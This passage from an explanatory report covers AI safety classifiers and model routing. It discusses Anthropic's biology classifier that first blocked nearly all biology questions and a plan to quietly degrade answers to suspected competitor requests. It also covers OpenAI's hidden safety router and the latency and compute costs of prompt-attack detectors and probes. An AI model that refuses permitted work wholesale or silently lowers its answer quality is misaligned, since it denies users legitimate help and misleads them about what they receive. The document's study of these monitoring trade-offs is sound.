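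Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at first to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

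### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could move a ChatGPT conversation to a stricter model when it touched on sensitive or emotional subjects. Many users objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that routing happens separately for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask (quoted in Willison, 2025).

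Routing each message separately limits the effect of a mistake, since the next message can return to the usual model. But The Decoder noted that users had to suspect a switch before asking about it. In an October 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth*, the company later explained that a "Used GPT-5" note sometimes appears under a reply. The thread began as a complaint about fiction and emotional depth, which a safety router is likely to interrupt. Turley's statement did not include figures for how often the router switched models or did so wrongly.

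Researchers raised the same objection when Anthropic planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling users, if a request seemed aimed at developing competing models. After the criticism, Anthropic decided within days to send those requests visibly to Opus 4.8 instead. A hidden response keeps attackers from learning what set off the alarm, but it also prevents honest users from correcting a false alarm and makes them doubt every answer they get.

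OpenAI gives users doing cybersecurity work more ways to respond to a false alarm. When its monitors flagged a request to GPT-5.3-Codex as risky, OpenAI sent the request to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead. It expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, and it let security professionals regain access by verifying their identity. It also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests. The later instructions for GPT-5.6 still describe temporary account-level checks, though users can report errors and can retry a delayed request with a faster, weaker model.

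### Delay and computing cost

A detector takes time to run on every turn, including turns where nothing is wrong. Albrethsen and colleagues timed the ten detectors in their comparison.

| Detector | Average delay per turn |
|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 and one other small classifier | 4 ms |
| DeepContext | 19 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 77 ms |
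| Google Cloud Model Armor | 81 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 125 ms |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 235 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 317 ms |

The figures for the three cloud services and GPT-5 nano include network time. The others were measured on a fast GPU, but DeepContext took 474 ms on a CPU. The paper also gives two delays for Granite Guardian, 125 ms in its table and 1,430 ms in its discussion, so a team should time any detector on its own equipment.

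Two stages save computing as well as false alarms. If the first check costs c₁ on every exchange and the second costs c₂ on a share q of them, the average cost is

c = c₁ + q × c₂

In an early two-stage version of Anthropic's system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what running the second classifier on all traffic would use. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so Anthropic had to make its next reduction there.

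It replaced the first classifier with a probe, which reuses numbers the protected model has already computed. The researchers estimate that, for open models, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The table shows computation relative to the older design, which used separate classifiers for requests and replies.

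| Design | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% |

The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1%. A company that rents a closed model can't build its own probe, but it can still use a small text classifier as a first stage. If a hypothetical first stage took 19 ms on every turn and a one-second policy check ran on 2% of turns, the average added delay would be 39 ms. Most customers wouldn't notice the delay, and the few wrongly flagged by the first stage would usually wait an extra second.
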